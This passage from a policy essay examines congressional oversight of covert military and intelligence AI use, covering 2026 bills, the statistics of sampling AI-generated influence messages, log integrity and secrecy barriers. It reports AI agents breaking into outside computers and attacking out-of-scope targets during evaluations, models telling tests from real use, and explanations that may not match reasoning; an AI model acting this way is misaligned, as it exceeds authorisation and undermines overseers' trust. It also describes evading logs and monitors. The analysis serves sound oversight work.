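The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), a U.S. Senate bill, comes closest to Deeks's statute. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It would require the Department of Defense to treat certain uses of AI as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting and for cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's systems.

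Before the military could use such a system in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. That official would have to make sure the department had tested the system, reviewed its legality and set up logs "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". The defense secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead notify them up to 48 hours afterwards, with an explanation. The notice would have to identify the people accountable for the system.

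This would give Congress more than it gets under NSPM-11, but the bill has some important gaps for covert use:

- It applies only to the Department of Defense, so the CIA's systems fall outside it.
- The secretary has to give notice once for each category of use, so later operations in the same category need none.
- Influence campaigns are not on the list of high-consequence uses. The secretary could add them, or might decide that running fake accounts counts as a cyber operation.

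The bill would also require suppliers of frontier models to report within seven days any previously undisclosed dangerous behaviour, including "unauthorized autonomous action". The secretary would then have another seven days to tell the committees.

Section 705 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027 would require the Director of National Intelligence to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before an intelligence agency deploys it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, says the reports would cover the advantages and risks of the use and plans for testing it. The committees do not now receive this kind of prior notice. But an agency that had already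 used a model for propaganda in one country could argue that using it in another was not novel.

Section 703 of the U.S. Congress bill would have the director examine whether officials can trace each AI agent's actions to the cleared person it is working for. He would then issue guidance, and would have to "consider" procedures for logging what agents do and reversing unauthorised actions. This is much weaker than a duty to keep logs. The clause also concerns what agents do to the intelligence agencies' own information, so it might not cover a message that an agent sends to a foreign voter.

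The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May and published its report on 5 August. Senator Ron Wyden voted against the bill and called it "a dramatic retreat" from decades of oversight. He objected that it would end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Deeks relies on these lawyers, among others, to question secret uses of AI. Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich also protested that the majority had prevented debate on certain classified activities, which they could not describe in public.

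The House intelligence committee approved its own version of the bill in July. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that it would create a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies and provide more money for frontier models. The officer would advise the director and lead the adoption of AI, and so would not be an independent check. The bill would also give law enforcement powers to the intelligence agencies' inspector general, Christopher Fox, who argued that such powers would have helped investigators find earlier abuses sooner and preserve the evidence.

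The House also passed its annual defence bill on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206. The bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Department of Defense, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own version. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

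### Approving a plan and sampling the conduct

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during security evaluations. British government testers also saw an agent attack simulated targets outside the scope of its task. An agency could therefore win approval for an honest plan, and its AI agents could still carry out an operation that nobody approved.

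An invented example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose an agency wants to turn public opinion in another country against a planned naval base. The president signs a finding, and AI agents run thousands of fake accounts that send 200,000 messages a day. The terms forbid threats, false medical claims and messages to Americans.

Under Kennedy, the Special Group approved 163 operations in about 34 months, or roughly five a month. It could have discussed and approved this operation as one item at a single meeting. But nobody could read everything the agents wrote. At two minutes a message, one day's output would take about 6,700 hours to read, a full day's work for more than 800 people.

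The committee can approve the plan, but it has to sample the messages to check that they comply with its terms. If a share p of the messages breaks the terms, the chance that n randomly chosen messages all comply is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one message in a thousand is a breach, reviewers need to check about 3,000 messages at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one breach. That takes about 100 hours, or a week's work for three people. The same 3,000 checks would be enough for a single day's messages or a month's six million, because the total hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

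| Share of messages in breach | Breaches in a month | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | about 300 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | about 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 600 | about 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.001% | 60 | about 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

Random checks are bad at finding rare breaches, which may be the most serious ones. Sixty death threats a month could get somebody killed, yet a team that read 3,000 messages would have only about a 3 percent chance of seeing any of them. A second AI model could read every message and flag suspicious ones. Reviewers would still need to check some of the messages it didn't flag, to learn what it misses. The second model should probably come from a different supplier, since two copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

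The arithmetic also depends on a complete log. If the operator deletes the 6,000 offending messages first, the reviewers will find nothing wrong and their 95 percent figure will be meaningless. Someone other than the operator should receive and keep a copy of each log entry as the system writes it. Engineers can also make later deletions detectable by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous one. Neither safeguard helps if an officer runs some of the messages through a second, unlogged system, much as the CIA used a separate cable channel for Track II. Reviewers might catch this by comparing the log with computing bills or the number of posts on the accounts.

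Finally, sampling messages works only if reviewers can recognise a breach from one message alone. They could easily recognise a death threat. But if the terms forbid making a fringe opinion look like the majority view, each message might be harmless on its own, and only the pattern across hundreds of accounts would break the rule. An agent might also befriend a journalist over several weeks before asking for anything improper. In either case, reviewers would have to sample whole accounts or conversations. If each took 20 minutes to read, 3,000 checks would take 1,000 hours.

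Sampling usually finds a breach only after people have received the message. A committee could limit the damage by letting the agents start with a few thousand messages, reading a large share of them, and only then allowing the operation to grow.

### What secrecy makes hard

Reviewers need people who understand AI, few of whom have security clearances. According to Deeks's book, the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, a group of experts that Congress created, interviewed many officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". The Senate intelligence committee wants leading AI researchers and suppliers to get faster clearances, or one-time permission to learn a particular secret, so that they can guard against foreign spies. The same method could bring an expert into a single inquiry, but the expert should not work for the company that sold the agency its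 model.

The expert also needs access to the system the agency used, including its instructions, tools and data sources. Canada's NSIRA has said that it may inspect some agencies' systems directly. S. 4615 would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center provide a test-bed for private and academic researchers. They could use it to learn how a model tends to fail, but not what an agency told it to do in a particular country.

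Compartments make this worse, because an operation, the AI tool and the intelligence it draws on may each be in a different one. The Senate committee complained in its August report that barriers between military and intelligence compartments impede its oversight of space programmes. The defense secretary may limit briefings on some of the Pentagon's most secret programmes, called waived special access programmes, to the leaders of the relevant committees and a few staff. Patell and Guest propose barring this status for programmes derived from AI. They are mainly thinking of weapons, but the Pentagon could hide an influence tool in the same way.

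Realistic testing is difficult too. In an influence operation, the agents use live accounts and argue with strangers who may try to trick them. Testers without access to the operation have to invent these accounts and exchanges. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, though less well than people could. Replaying logs of past operations would be more realistic, but everyone involved would need clearance for those operations.

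### Could AI operations be easier to audit?

There is a good argument that a logged AI operation could be easier to review than a human one. An agent's log can be far more complete than the notes Cold War officials kept, and investigators can search all of it in minutes. They can also rerun the same model with the same instructions, or with one sentence changed, to see whether it repeats the behaviour, which they could not do with a case officer.

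The argument also weakens Deeks's point about opacity. The committees that reviewed covert action could not read an officer's mind, and they judged him by what he did and said. Investigators could question him under oath, though, and he could go to prison for lying. A model can explain its answer on request, but the explanation may not match how it reached that answer, so reviewers should not treat it as testimony.

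For any of this to work, the agency must keep the log long after the operation ends, and reviewers must be able to read it without the agency's permission. Someone must also keep the exact version of the model used, because agencies will replace their models often and a newer one may behave differently. Agencies will reasonably object that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal a complete record of a deniable operation. Encrypting the log so that it takes two keys to read, one held by the agency and one by the review body, would reduce that risk and stop either from reading the log alone.

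Even the best log won't record a spoken order. If a senior official tells an officer to let the agents go further, the log will record only that the officer relaxed a setting.
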